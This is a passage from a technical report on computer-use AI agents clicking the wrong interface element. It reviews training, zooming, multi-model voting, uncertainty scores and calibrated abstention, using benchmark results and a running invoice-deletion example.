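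Published evidence doesn't trace this purchase, or any of the five serious mistakes in Operator's test, to a misclick. That is only weak evidence that misclicks are harmless, because misclicks are hard to identify afterwards. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies and lists 36 kinds of failure in AI agents, including clicks on the wrong interface element. But a person who finds that an invoice is missing or that an email went to a stranger can't tell from that alone whether the agent clicked the wrong button, misread the row or misunderstood the request.

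To tell a misclick from a wrong choice, an investigator needs the screenshot the agent was working from, the coordinates it returned and what it said it was about to click. For example, an agent might click the bin icon beside invoice 4602 when it should have deleted 4518. If it wrote "Delete invoice 4518" before clicking, it misclicked, but if it wrote "Delete invoice 4602", it had already chosen the wrong invoice.

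## Can training, zooming or several models reduce wrong clicks?

Training, zooming and using several models can all reduce wrong clicks, at least on tests with tiny targets. Training one open model on common mistakes cut its misses on ScreenSpot-Pro from 45% to 34%. Zooming in cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's misses by about two-thirds, and choosing among three models' clicks gave a lower miss rate than any of the three alone. But targets that an instruction identifies by position remain much harder to hit, and a close-up can cut off the row label that an agent needs.

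### Training on common mistakes

Ordinary click training gives a model a screenshot, an instruction and the right coordinates. It doesn't tell the model which wrong element it is likely to choose. Zhang and colleagues, who found that different models often click the same distractor, turned those mistakes into training material. Their method, ConClick, works as follows:

1. Two open models, GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B, attempt a large set of training examples. If both click the same wrong element, it becomes a candidate distractor.
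2. Gemini 3.5 Flash checks that the annotated target is right and the distractor wrong. This left 4,292 pairs, to which the researchers added the same number of ordinary examples.
3. During training, the model gives a score to the target, to the distractor and to up to three other regions that currently score high.
4. Besides the usual penalty for wrong coordinates, the model incurs two penalties (losses) that grow as the distractors' scores approach or exceed the target's.

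The scores come from attention. Just before the model starts its answer, the last position of the prompt attends more strongly to some visual tokens than to others. ConClick learns how much weight to give each attention head and combines them into one score sᵢ for each visual token i. The score of a region is

S(region) = log(average of exp(sᵢ) over the region's tokens).

A few strongly attended tokens are enough to give a region a high score, and averaging stops large elements from scoring highest just because they cover more tokens.

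The ranking loss compares the target with all the other candidates:

L_rank = −log( exp(S_target) / Σ exp(S_region) ),

where the sum runs over the target and its rivals. The loss is close to zero only if the target far outscores every one of them. The margin loss looks only at the known distractor:

L_margin = log(1 + exp(0.3 + S_distractor − S_target)).

It pushes the target's score above the distractor's by more than a small margin, here 0.3.

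Suppose the target is the bin icon in the last row of the invoice list, and the only other candidate is a distractor, the bin one row up. If the target scores 1.0 and the distractor 1.2, the ranking loss is about 0.80 and the margin loss about 0.97. If training raises the target's score to 2.2, the losses fall to about 0.31 and 0.40.

The table shows how each ingredient affects Qwen3-VL-8B's clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. "Other misses", which are mostly clicks on the background, are calculated from the other two columns.

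| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Hits | Clicks on another element | Other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary training, random examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| Ordinary training, ConClick's examples | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% |
| The same examples with both extra losses | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| The same model with a second look | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% |

Almost half of the training gain, 5.2 of 11.3 points, came from ordinary training on random examples. Some of that may come from a change in the prompt, because the untrained model gave coordinates in pixels and the trained versions used a 1000 by 1000 grid. The two extra training losses added 3.6 points.

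Although the method targets clicks on wrong elements, training cut these by only a tenth, compared with about two-thirds for other misses. The extra loss terms account for more than half of the drop in wrong-element clicks, so they seem to work as intended, but weakly.

The benefit also depends on the model. Compared with ordinary training on random examples, the full method gained 6.1 points on Qwen3-VL-8B, 2.4 on the larger Qwen3-VL-30B and 1.1 on InternVL3.5-8B.

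### Looking again elsewhere

The last row of the table adds ReClick, a procedure that runs when the trained model is in use. The model first clicks on the full screenshot. ReClick then takes four large overlapping regions that together cover the screen and picks the two with the highest scores. It adds a smaller crop around the first click, doubles the size of all three crops and asks the model to click in each.

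That gives four candidate clicks. The program scores each one on the probability the model assigns to its coordinates in the other views that contain them, and on how close it is to the other candidates. It then picks the candidate with the best combined score.

Nearly all the benefit came from looking at other parts of the screen. With only the crop around the first click, accuracy was 66.3%, barely above the 66.0% without a second look. This makes sense if the model's wrong clicks are usually some distance from the correct element. The learned scores mattered less, since choosing the crops with a fixed attention measure still gave 72.2% accuracy.

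### Zooming in on the first click

A closer look at the same place can help much more when the model originally received a shrunken screenshot, as closed models often do. Shi and colleagues tested a simple two-stage zoom on three such models:

1. The model clicks on the whole screenshot.
2. The program cuts out a region a third as wide and a third as high, centred on that click, without shrinking it.
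3. The model clicks again in the crop, and the program converts the answer back to a position on the full screen.

In one case, the instruction for an Excel menu was "only allow values from a list". Gemini 3.8 Flash first clicked "Time", then clicked "List" in the cropped image.

On 200 ScreenSpot-Pro items, the miss rate fell from 35.5% to 12.5% for Gemini and from 22% to 13% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1's fell from 11.5% to 10%, which could be chance. Asking the same model for three clicks and taking a vote barely changed any model's miss rate, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

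Gemini probably gained the most because it represents any image with about 1,090 tokens, so a crop gives it far more tokens for the same area of the screen. Some of Sonnet's gain came from restoring detail that the researchers had removed by shrinking its images to at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total, although the model can take images up to 2,576 pixels long. On a 4K screen, this shrinks a 24-pixel icon to 9 pixels, and the crop restores it to 24. When the researchers shrank the crops too, Sonnet's accuracy fell by 9 points. Enlarging the crops beyond their original size didn't help.

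### Choosing among three models

A vote among one model's repeated clicks can't help if all of them are wrong, so Shi and colleagues also combined different models. GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 each produce a click with two-stage zoom. The program groups clicks that are no more than 1.5% of the screen's longer side apart. Gemini then looks at a crop with each click marked and rates how likely each click is to hit the target. The best-rated click in each group represents the group.

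If there is only one group, its representative is the answer. Otherwise, Gemini compares the representatives in pairs and is shown each pair in both orders. A representative wins a comparison only if Gemini picks it both times. The group with the most wins provides the click.

The researchers tried this on another 600 ScreenSpot-Pro items. "Crop first" in the table is their simplified version of GUI-Lens, which has one model narrow down the region before clicking.

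| Method | Misses out of 600 | Miss rate | Model calls per item | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 with zoom | 82 | 13.7% | 2.0 | $0.0085 |
| GPT-6.1 with zoom, three times, vote | 76 | 12.7% | 6.0 | $0.0255 |
| Three models, vote | 74 | 12.3% | 6.0 | $0.0205 |
| Crop first | 69 | 11.5% | 2.0 | $0.0117 |
| Three models, ratings only | 61 | 10.2% | 9.0 | $0.0257 |
| Three models, ratings and comparison | 56 | 9.3% | 9.5 | $0.0273 |

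The full method corrected 34 of GPT-6.1's misses and turned 8 of its hits into misses. Its lead over GPT-6.1 is clearly statistically significant, but its lead over the much cheaper crop-first method falls just short of significance. The pairwise comparison corrected 8 items and spoiled 3, which isn't good evidence that it adds anything to the ratings.

To find out where the remaining misses come from, Shi and colleagues split the miss rate into three parts:

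miss rate = F + L + W

- F is the share of items for which no model's click was right.
- L is the share for which a right click existed, but a wrong one represented its group.
- W is the share for which a right click represented its group, but the program chose another group.

Of the 56 misses, 43 belong to F, 3 to L and 10 to W, so choosing perfectly among the same clicks could remove only 13. Reducing F requires a model that succeeds where the others fail. Here, trying a different model helped more than giving the same model another attempt. On the 82 items that GPT-6.1 missed, its second attempt was right 18% of the time, compared with 29% for Sonnet and 37% for Gemini. Adding Sonnet cut the number of items without a right click from 82 to 58, and then adding Gemini cut it to 43.

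More candidates also create more chances to choose the wrong one. The plain vote had the same candidates as the full method but rejected a correct click on 31 items, compared with 13 for the full method. Adding the crop-first click as a fourth candidate reduced the number of items with no correct candidate from 43 to 36, but total misses fell only from 56 to 54, and the cost rose by half.

On 499 of the 600 items, all the clicks formed a single group. The answer was still wrong on 29 of these, just over half of the method's misses. A method that applies only when models disagree can't correct these shared errors.

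### Cost and delay

Choosing among three models costs about 1.9 cents more per click than using GPT-6.1 with zoom and avoids about 4 misses per 100 clicks on these targets, or roughly 43 cents per avoided miss. A 250-click task would cost about $6.80 instead of $2.10.

If a model misses only 1% of ordinary buttons and the method still removes about a third of the misses, each avoided miss costs about $6. That could be worth paying before a deletion or a payment, but hardly for opening a menu.

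Zooming and checking also add delay. In *AdaGround*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) timed several approaches on ScreenSpot-Pro with Qwen3-VL-8B on one graphics card. On average, a single click took 4.7 seconds, a click with one zoom took 7.3 seconds, and their full method took 24.9 seconds. The full method tries two kinds of zoom, uses the same model to check whether each marked click is on the right element, and tries again if the result is doubtful.

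The three-model method can run many of its calls at the same time, but when the models disagree it still needs at least four in sequence: a proposed click, a proposed click on a zoomed view, a rating and a comparison. All of them use the original screenshot, and the screen has more time to change before the agent clicks.

### Miss rates in late 2026

A newer model can reduce misses more than any of these additions. *GroundAnything* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 93.17% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a miss rate of 6.8%, close to the 7.3% OpenAI reports. *MHVF* (2026) collects published results for systems that add cropping or other aids to existing models. The table combines those figures with results from the methods above.

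| System | Miss rate, ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% |
| Three models, ratings and comparison (600 items) | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens | 12.1% |
| KV-Ground-8B with DART | 19.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with Re-Prefill and zoom | 19.9% |
| GroundAnything | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with AdaGround | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with ConClick and ReClick | 27.6% |

Prompts and image sizes differ between studies, so small differences in their scores mean little. No ScreenSpot-Pro results seem to be public yet for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models. Nobody seems to have published a test of the three-model method with models as good as GPT-6 Astra, so it's unclear how much the method would still reduce wrong clicks.

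These rates are also a poor guide to everyday screens. Without any zoom, Qwen3-VL-32B missed 44.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro but 5.3% in ScreenSpot-v2. The median target measures 24 pixels on its shorter side in ScreenSpot-Pro and 85 in ScreenSpot-v2. AdaGround brought no significant improvement on the larger targets.

### A sharper picture or better judgement?

Zooming makes the target larger and removes most of the other elements from view. AdaGround's experiments separate these two effects, using a model that already receives a 4K screenshot at full resolution.

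The researchers measured size in visual tokens. If the shorter side of a target is s pixels, the program enlarges the view by a factor k, and each token covers a square of side π pixels, then the target spans

σ = s × k / π

tokens. For Qwen3-VL, π is 32, so a 24-pixel icon spans 0.75 tokens, and 1.5 after the program doubles its width and height. Cropping raised accuracy by about 8 to 11 points for targets that spanned less than one token, and brought no significant gain for those that already spanned two or more.

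For Qwen3-VL-8B, much of the benefit of zooming apparently comes from having fewer elements to choose from. Cropping screenshots without enlarging them raised the model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 8.1 points. Enlarging the whole screenshot made targets about 1.7 times as wide but changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

Even an ideal crop leaves most failures unfixed. The researchers centred a crop on the correct element, which requires knowing the answer in advance. This fixed only 287 of the model's 787 failures and turned 50 correct answers into wrong ones. In a separate run with an enlarged crop around the model's own first click, 618 failures remained. In 322 of these, more than half, the model chose wrongly even though the target was inside the crop.

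UI-Vision shows more directly whether zooming helps with relations, because it has a separate set of spatial instructions.

| Model and method | Basic | Functional | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, whole screen | 29.2% | 30.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one zoom | 33.6% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AdaGround | 37.0% | 38.7% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, whole screen | 44.2% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
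| Qwen3-VL-32B, one zoom | 50.5% | 50.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, AdaGround | 52.5% | 51.7% | 38.4% |

AdaGround raised the 8B model's accuracy by about the same amount on all three kinds of instruction, which looks like a general improvement in finding things. The gap between basic and spatial instructions therefore hardly changed (17.4 points before, 16.6 after). For the 32B model, the gap narrowed from 21.6 to 14.1 points, and most of the narrowing came from the steps beyond a single zoom.

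A likely reason is that AdaGround asks the model about a marked click, and marks also helped GPT-5 with relational instructions. So the method may help the 32B model use its existing understanding of relations without improving that understanding. AdaGround still misses more than six in ten spatial targets.

*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes another zooming method, which raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons in office software from 35.8% to 67.9%. Like the previous method's, its results varied by benchmark. Its best overall result on ScreenSpot-Pro was 75.9%, but it reached only 44.7% on UI-Vision.

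### When zooming removes the answer

Zooming in could reduce accuracy in the invoice list. Suppose the list fills a 1920×1080 screen, with invoice numbers on the left and bin icons at the right edge, and the agent has to delete the duplicate in the last row. A two-stage zoom around a bin produces a 640×360-pixel crop that contains all five bins but none of the invoice numbers. Even if the amounts are still visible, three of the five rows show 386.50, so a model that first clicked on the wrong one of those three could not use the crop to correct its mistake.

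AdaGround's developers found the same problem with spreadsheets, where a close-up of a cell usually excludes the row and column headers. One Qwen model interpreted 20 instructions as requests for a particular cell, and the other interpreted 23 that way. They hit 15 and 17 of those targets from the whole screen, but each hit only 13 after zooming and rechecking.

The developers' remedy is to find the two headers separately and combine their coordinates:

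click = (x of the column header, y of the row header).

With this rule the models hit 15 and 18, no real improvement on skipping the zoom, so the rule mainly prevented the harm zooming had caused. But the idea would suit the invoice list. An agent could find the right row by its text, then take the vertical position from that row and the horizontal position from the column of bins. Wang and colleagues use the idea only for spreadsheets, and it would fail if the table were tilted or a row spanned several lines with the bin at the top.

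### Training aimed at relations

If zooming mostly helps a model find things, better relational judgement probably has to come from training. ConClick could help in principle, because when the target and the distractor are identical bins in neighbouring rows, the model can tell them apart only by row. But the researchers don't report how many of their pairs are like this. They also left UI-Vision out of their final tests because their training data includes some of it, so they have no results for its spatial instructions.

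Reinforcement learning is the other main approach. *BAMI* (2026) traces its spread in GUI grounding to GRPO, a method from the language model DeepSeek-R1. In GRPO, the model attempts the same item several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. Some versions give a larger reward the closer a click lands to the target's centre. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a version whose reward falls faster with distance for small elements, so clicking a close button requires more precision than clicking a banner.

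Such rewards teach a model to aim better, but they teach relations between elements only if the training instructions mention them. *BiGrounder* (2026) has the model generate varied instructions for an element, some of which refer to its neighbours. In one example, the model confused the Slack icon with the neighbouring "Activities" before this training and located it correctly afterwards, but this doesn't show how often the training helps. The only other hint is GTA1-7B's lead on relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed.

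The reward can also be unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* warns, based on work in robotics, that a learned judge can misread spatial relations or reward things that only look right. If the judge can't tell which row a bin icon belongs to, it will sometimes reward a click that deletes the wrong invoice.

Relational instructions don't need such a judge, however. Wang and colleagues' program for GUI-Perturbed records the box around each correct element, so training could reward any click that lands inside it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines these instructions with reinforcement learning. It would be a better test of whether training can reduce relational errors than the light fine-tuning that failed to improve UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

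## Can a wrong click be caught before it happens?

Automatic checks can stop many wrong clicks, but those tested so far also miss some and block some correct clicks. When a second, cheaper model also looked for the target, disagreement between the two models flagged 61% of GPT-6.1's misses and about a tenth of its correct clicks. Comparing GPT-6.1's answer with a second answer of its own flagged only 17% of the misses. Statistical methods can limit the share of wrong clicks among those an agent carries out, but only on screens similar to those in the data used to calibrate the methods.

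### Asking the same model again

The simplest check is to ask the model for a second click and stop if the two are far apart. This works only if the model misses in a different place each time, but it usually misses in the same place. Shi and colleagues tested the check on 260 items from ScreenSpot-Pro and the easier ScreenSpot-v2. When GPT-6.1 missed, its second click landed in the same wrong place 83% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

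Asking a model to review its own work has a similar weakness. When the researchers had models edit their own lists of screen elements, the models confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate, so the review brought no net gain.

A different question can get more out of the same model. In AdaGround, the zooming method from the previous section, the program draws a red circle at the proposed click and asks the model whether the circle is on the right element. The score is

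v = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. Wang and colleagues used this score to choose between the clicks from two kinds of zoom. On 227 ScreenSpot-Pro items, exactly one of the two clicks was right, and Qwen3-VL-8B picked it on 177 (78%). Always trusting the better kind of zoom would have been right on 144.

The score is much less useful as a warning of a wrong click, because the model approves too many clicks. In 304 of 1,066 comparisons, the two clicks' scores tied to four decimal places, mostly at 1.0000. Only one click was right in 56 of these ties, and the check picked it 28 times, no better than chance. An agent that stopped only on low scores would have gone ahead with most of the wrong clicks in these ties.

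### Asking a different model

Shi and colleagues also compared each model's click with a click from the cheapest of the other models. The alarm went off if the distance between the two clicks was more than 1.5% of the screen's longer side. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Misses out of 260 | Caught by same model | False alarms | Caught by other model | False alarms |
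|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 23 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | 19 | 6 | 37 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 with zoom | 20 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with zoom | 27 | 11 | 7 | 21 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with zoom | 25 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 21 |

Without zoom, the second model wrongly flagged 23 of GPT-6.1's 237 correct clicks (9.7%), and the repeated call wrongly flagged 7 (3.0%). The miss rate was 8.9% across all clicks, 4.0% among those the second model did not flag, and 7.6% among those the repeated call did not flag.

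Part of the second model's advantage comes from flagging more clicks. With distances chosen so that each alarm flagged about 18 of GPT-6.1's clicks, the second model caught 9 of the 23 misses and the repeated call caught 6, a small difference. But even at the strictest distance tested, the repeated call left GPT-6.1 with a miss rate of 7.0%, while the second model could lower it to between 3% and 4%.

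At the rate in this test, a task with 250 clicks would produce about 24 false alarms. Ordinary buttons would probably produce fewer false alarms, but models also miss them less often. If a model missed only 1% of its targets, and the second model flagged misses and correct clicks at the same rates as in the test, about 6% of the flagged clicks would be real misses, compared with 38% in the test (14 of 37). Checking with a second model therefore makes more sense before a deletion or a payment than before every click.

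The distance rule also works poorly for dense lists. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, its 1.5% threshold is 29 pixels. Rows in the invoice list are 32 pixels tall, so clicks on the exact centres of two neighbouring bins would barely set off the alarm. If each click were 2 pixels closer to the other, the alarm would not go off, even though the two clicks delete different invoices.

### When the models agree on the wrong element

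In 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 misses, the second model clicked in the same wrong place. This would be very rare if the two models erred independently, because a screen has so many wrong places to click. The census of small models' misclicks also found that different models often choose the same distractor.

Agreement is still useful evidence. In the three-model test from the previous section, the final answer was wrong 5.8% of the time when all the clicks landed close together and 27% of the time when they didn't.

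Checking the agreed clicks again could easily add more errors than it removes. A further check that corrected half of the 29 errors among them (about 15) would still add errors overall if it also spoiled more than about 3.1% of the 470 correct clicks.

Shi and colleagues also prove that nobody can, in general, certify an answer from the models' outputs alone, because two different screens can produce the same outputs. For example, three models might all click the bin icon in the last row of the invoice list, and do the same when the last two rows are swapped. The models agree both times, but they choose the right invoice to delete in only one case.

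These checks also can't catch a mistake the agent made before it looked for the target. If the agent wrongly decides to delete invoice 4602, every model may correctly find the bin beside that invoice.

### Measuring how far a model's clicks spread

Repeating a click once gives a yes-or-no signal. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) instead take ten clicks from the same model and measure how widely they spread. They then use labelled examples to decide how much spread is too much.

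The first part works like this:

1. The model answers the same request ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. One of the ten, picked at random, becomes the proposed click.
2. The program divides the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and calculates the share of clicks in each. It drops any patch with no more than 30% of the share of the fullest one.
3. It joins neighbouring patches into regions and gives each region a score S, the average share of its patches. Dividing each score by the total gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on.
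4. It combines three measures of spread into one uncertainty score U.

With M regions, in order from the highest score to the lowest, the three measures are

- ambiguity: A = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁
- entropy: E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log M
- lack of concentration: D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

and the combined score is

U = 0.6D + 0.2E + 0.2A.

Suppose seven of the ten clicks land on the bin in the last row of the invoice list and three on the bin above it. Then A ≈ 0.43, E ≈ 0.88 and D = 0.42, so U ≈ 0.51. An even split between the two bins raises U to 0.70. If all ten clicks land in one region, a rule for that case sets A to 0.1, E and D are zero, and U is 0.02.

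The score can understate uncertainty when targets are very small and close together. If the bins were only 20 pixels apart, clicks on two neighbouring bins could fall in adjacent patches, which the program would join into one region. The same seven-to-three split would then score only 0.10, although the clicks would be just as divided between the two invoices.

### From a spread to a limit on errors

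The second part of SafeGround turns the score into a rule for accepting a click. The developer chooses a limit α on the share of accepted clicks that may be wrong and supplies examples with known targets. For each possible threshold, the program counts the examples that score at or below it (n) and how many of those clicks are wrong (X).

The observed share X/n could be low by luck, so the program uses a cautious upper bound instead. This is the highest true error rate R at which X or fewer errors would still have at least a 5% chance:

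Pr(Binomial(n, R) ≤ X) ≥ 0.05.

It then picks the highest threshold whose bound is at most α. The table gives a made-up example with 200 labelled clicks, 150 of them right, and a limit of 10%.

| Threshold on U | Accepted | Wrong | Observed share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 11.7% |

The program would choose 0.3. At 0.5 the observed share is also below 10%, but the bound isn't. At 0.3 the agent refuses 100 of the 200 clicks, including 54 that were right.

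In use, the agent makes a new click if it scores 0.3 or less. Otherwise it declines (abstention) or passes the request to a stronger model. Wang and colleagues guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, no more than a share α of the accepted clicks will be wrong.

That 95% is slightly optimistic. The proof covers one threshold at a time, but the program tries every score in the data as a threshold and keeps the highest one that passes, so there are many chances for one to pass by luck. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that Learn then Test, the general method behind SafeGround, treats the choice as a multiple-testing problem for this reason.

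### What SafeGround achieved

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGround on six open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They randomly split ScreenSpot-Pro into calibration and test sets 100 times. The share of wrong clicks among accepted clicks stayed below the chosen limit for every model.

However, the limits were very loose. The strictest in the main results is 34%, so up to about a third of the accepted clicks could be wrong. The table shows four of the models, with the strictest limit for each in those results. In the last column, Gemini 3 Pro handles the refused clicks.

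| Model | Accuracy alone | Limit on wrong clicks | Must refuse at least | Accuracy with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 34% | 21% | 58.7% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7% | 34% | 31% | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 34% | 37% | 53.7% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 46% | 13% | 53.1% |

The fourth column follows from the two before it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is right on about 42 clicks in 100. If at least 66% of accepted clicks must be right, it can accept no more than 63 (42 / 0.66) and must refuse at least 37. The actual number of refusals is higher because the score can't separate right from wrong clicks perfectly.

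Stricter limits were often impossible to meet because some wrong clicks had as little spread as the right ones. When a limit can't be met, the program reports this before the agent starts work.

Holo1.5-7B reached the highest accuracy of the six models when Gemini handled the clicks it refused. The combination was right on 58.7% of the targets, compared with 53.3% for Gemini alone. With GTA1-7B, the combination did no better than Gemini alone. The limit also covers only the clicks that the small model keeps, and even the best combination missed 41% of all targets.

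A more accurate model could meet a much stricter limit, but the spread of its answers may be a weaker sign of error. The method relies on the model's answers varying when it is unsure, and Wang and colleagues list near-deterministic models as a limitation. When sampling was less random, Holo1.5-3B's uncertainty score became clearly worse at separating right clicks from wrong ones. GPT-6.1, which repeats most of its wrong clicks, might give ten answers close together on the wrong element and get a low uncertainty score.

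### When the screens change

The guarantee assumes that future clicks resemble the labelled examples, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Even then, the limit holds only on average. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests a threshold of this kind on laser-based object detection. It notes that developers can set a separate threshold for each subset of the data, but that the resulting guarantee is not very informative if a subset has few examples.

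Suppose 90% of an agent's accepted clicks are on ordinary pages, where 1% are wrong, and 10% are in crowded lists, where 30% are wrong. Overall, 3.9% are wrong, which satisfies a 5% limit. If the agent moves to a job where half of its accepted clicks are in crowded lists, 15.5% will be wrong, even though the model and the threshold are the same.

A redesign can also break the assumption. In GUI-Perturbed, restyling the buttons changed which ones the models hit but barely changed average accuracy. A threshold set before the redesign may therefore no longer separate right clicks from wrong ones, even if the agent seems as accurate as before. Wang and colleagues calibrated and tested SafeGround on the same benchmark, so their results don't show how well it works on a new application or design.

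One remedy is to give more weight to the labelled examples that look most like the new screens. An example x gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which compares how common such a screen is now with how common it was before. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses such weights in another field and cautions that they restore the guarantee only if they are accurate. Large weights can also call for many more labelled examples, according to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). And no weighting helps with a kind of screen that the old data doesn't contain at all.

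The alternative is to watch for changes and recalibrate, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) suggests for a related method. The accounts clerk's firm would need to label a new set of clicks after each major update to its invoice software.

### Refusing when the target isn't there

Some clicks are wrong because the element named in the instruction isn't on the screen. OSWorld-G, a test of single clicks, has 564 instructions, including 54 that a model should decline for this reason. Models often click anyway. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, several specialised models declined none of the 54, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 39%.

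AdaGround can abstain based on two scores. The first, v, comes from the check on the marked click. The second, e, rates whether any element on the whole screen fits the instruction. The agent abstains only if the average of v and e is below 0.03, so both have to be very low.

| Model and rule | Correct refusals (of 54) | False refusals (of 510) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, whole-screen question only | 24 | 31 |
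| Qwen3-VL-8B, both questions | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, whole-screen question only | 34 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, both questions | 8 | 2 |

Asking both questions almost eliminates false refusals, but the agent still clicks in most cases where the target is absent. The whole-screen question causes more false refusals by itself because it often fails on small elements that are present but hard to see.

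The combined rule prevents very few ordinary wrong clicks. Without it, Qwen3-VL-8B missed about 95 of the 510 targets that were present. The rule caused four false refusals, and about three of them replaced clicks that would have missed, so it prevented only about 3 of the 95 misses.

### Which uncertainty score can a developer trust?

SafeGround's spread and AdaGround's yes-or-no question are two of many possible warning signs. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared 27 such signs on four open models and four sets of screenshots. They also tested eight on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

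AUROC measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong clicks from right ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. SafeGround's own tests gave values from 0.63 to 0.82.

On the open models, the most reliable scores came from methods that read the model's internal states, usually with a probe. They mostly reached 0.76 to 0.89. With closed models, developers can use only the model's answers, for example by checking whether repeated clicks agree or asking the model how confident it is.

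For each closed model, the table shows the best of the eight methods, chosen after the results were known. "Agreement" is the share of repeated clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the first.

| Screenshots | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.80 (agreement) | 0.65 (stated confidence) | 0.97 (stated confidence) |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.74 (agreement) | 0.73 (agreement) | 0.86 (stated confidence) |
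| OSWorld-G | 0.77 (stated confidence) | 0.62 (agreement) | 0.88 (stated confidence) |
| UI-Vision | 0.72 (stated confidence) | 0.65 (agreement) | 0.79 (agreement) |

No method is best in every case, and results on open models don't predict results on closed ones. The eight methods' ranking on the largest open model was almost unrelated to their rankings on the closed models (average correlation 0.08). Developers therefore have to test the methods on the model and kind of screen they plan to use.

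Gemini's 0.97 warrants caution. The model hit only 45% of the large targets in ScreenSpot-v2, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a far smaller model, hit 88%. Many of Gemini's misses therefore probably came from something other than poor vision, perhaps a problem with the coordinate format, and such errors may be easier to flag than ordinary ones.

Kumar and colleagues also drew a circle around each click, large enough to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the open models needed circles with a radius of 833 to 1,547 pixels. Circles that large would cover much of the screen, so a reliable estimate of where the target might be can still be too vague to act on.

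### The chance of an error and its cost

All these alarms estimate how likely a click is to be wrong, but an agent also needs to consider what a wrong click would do. Let p be the chance that the click is wrong, h the cost if it is, and c the cost of pausing to check. If pausing would prevent the harm, the agent should go ahead only when

p × h < c, or p < c / h.

Suppose a pause costs 50 cents of the clerk's time. Opening the wrong menu costs perhaps 2 cents, so the agent should never pause for that, however unsure it is. If deleting the wrong invoice costs $100 to fix, the agent should pause whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. For a payment of $1,240 that nobody can recover, the threshold is about 0.04%.

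A single limit on the share of wrong clicks doesn't account for how much harm each one does. If 4 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, SafeGround counts four errors whether those clicks opened the wrong menus or deleted the wrong invoices.

Kumar and colleagues rank wrong clicks by their distance from the target's centre, relative to the target's size. Clicking the bin icon one row away from the right one would therefore count as a milder error than clicking harmlessly on blank space across the screen. Even by this measure of severity, the best method for detecting errors was also the best for ranking their severity in only 2 of 16 combinations of open model and dataset.

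In principle, calibration can account for how serious each error is. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* describes a related method, conformal risk control, which limits the average loss instead of the share of errors. A developer could assign a loss of 1 to an irreversible mistake and 0.01 to a reversible one. If four of 100 accepted clicks opened the wrong menu, the average loss would be 0.0004, but if one of those four wrongly deleted something instead, it would be 0.0103. Someone would first have to label the effect of each wrong click, and no public set of misclicks seems to include such labels.

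The other obstacle is the amount of data required. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted clicks are wrong, a developer needs 299 accepted examples with no errors. For the 0.04% threshold on the payment, the developer needs about 7,400, and has to collect them again whenever the screens change enough to require a new calibration.

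## What should people and the surrounding software check?

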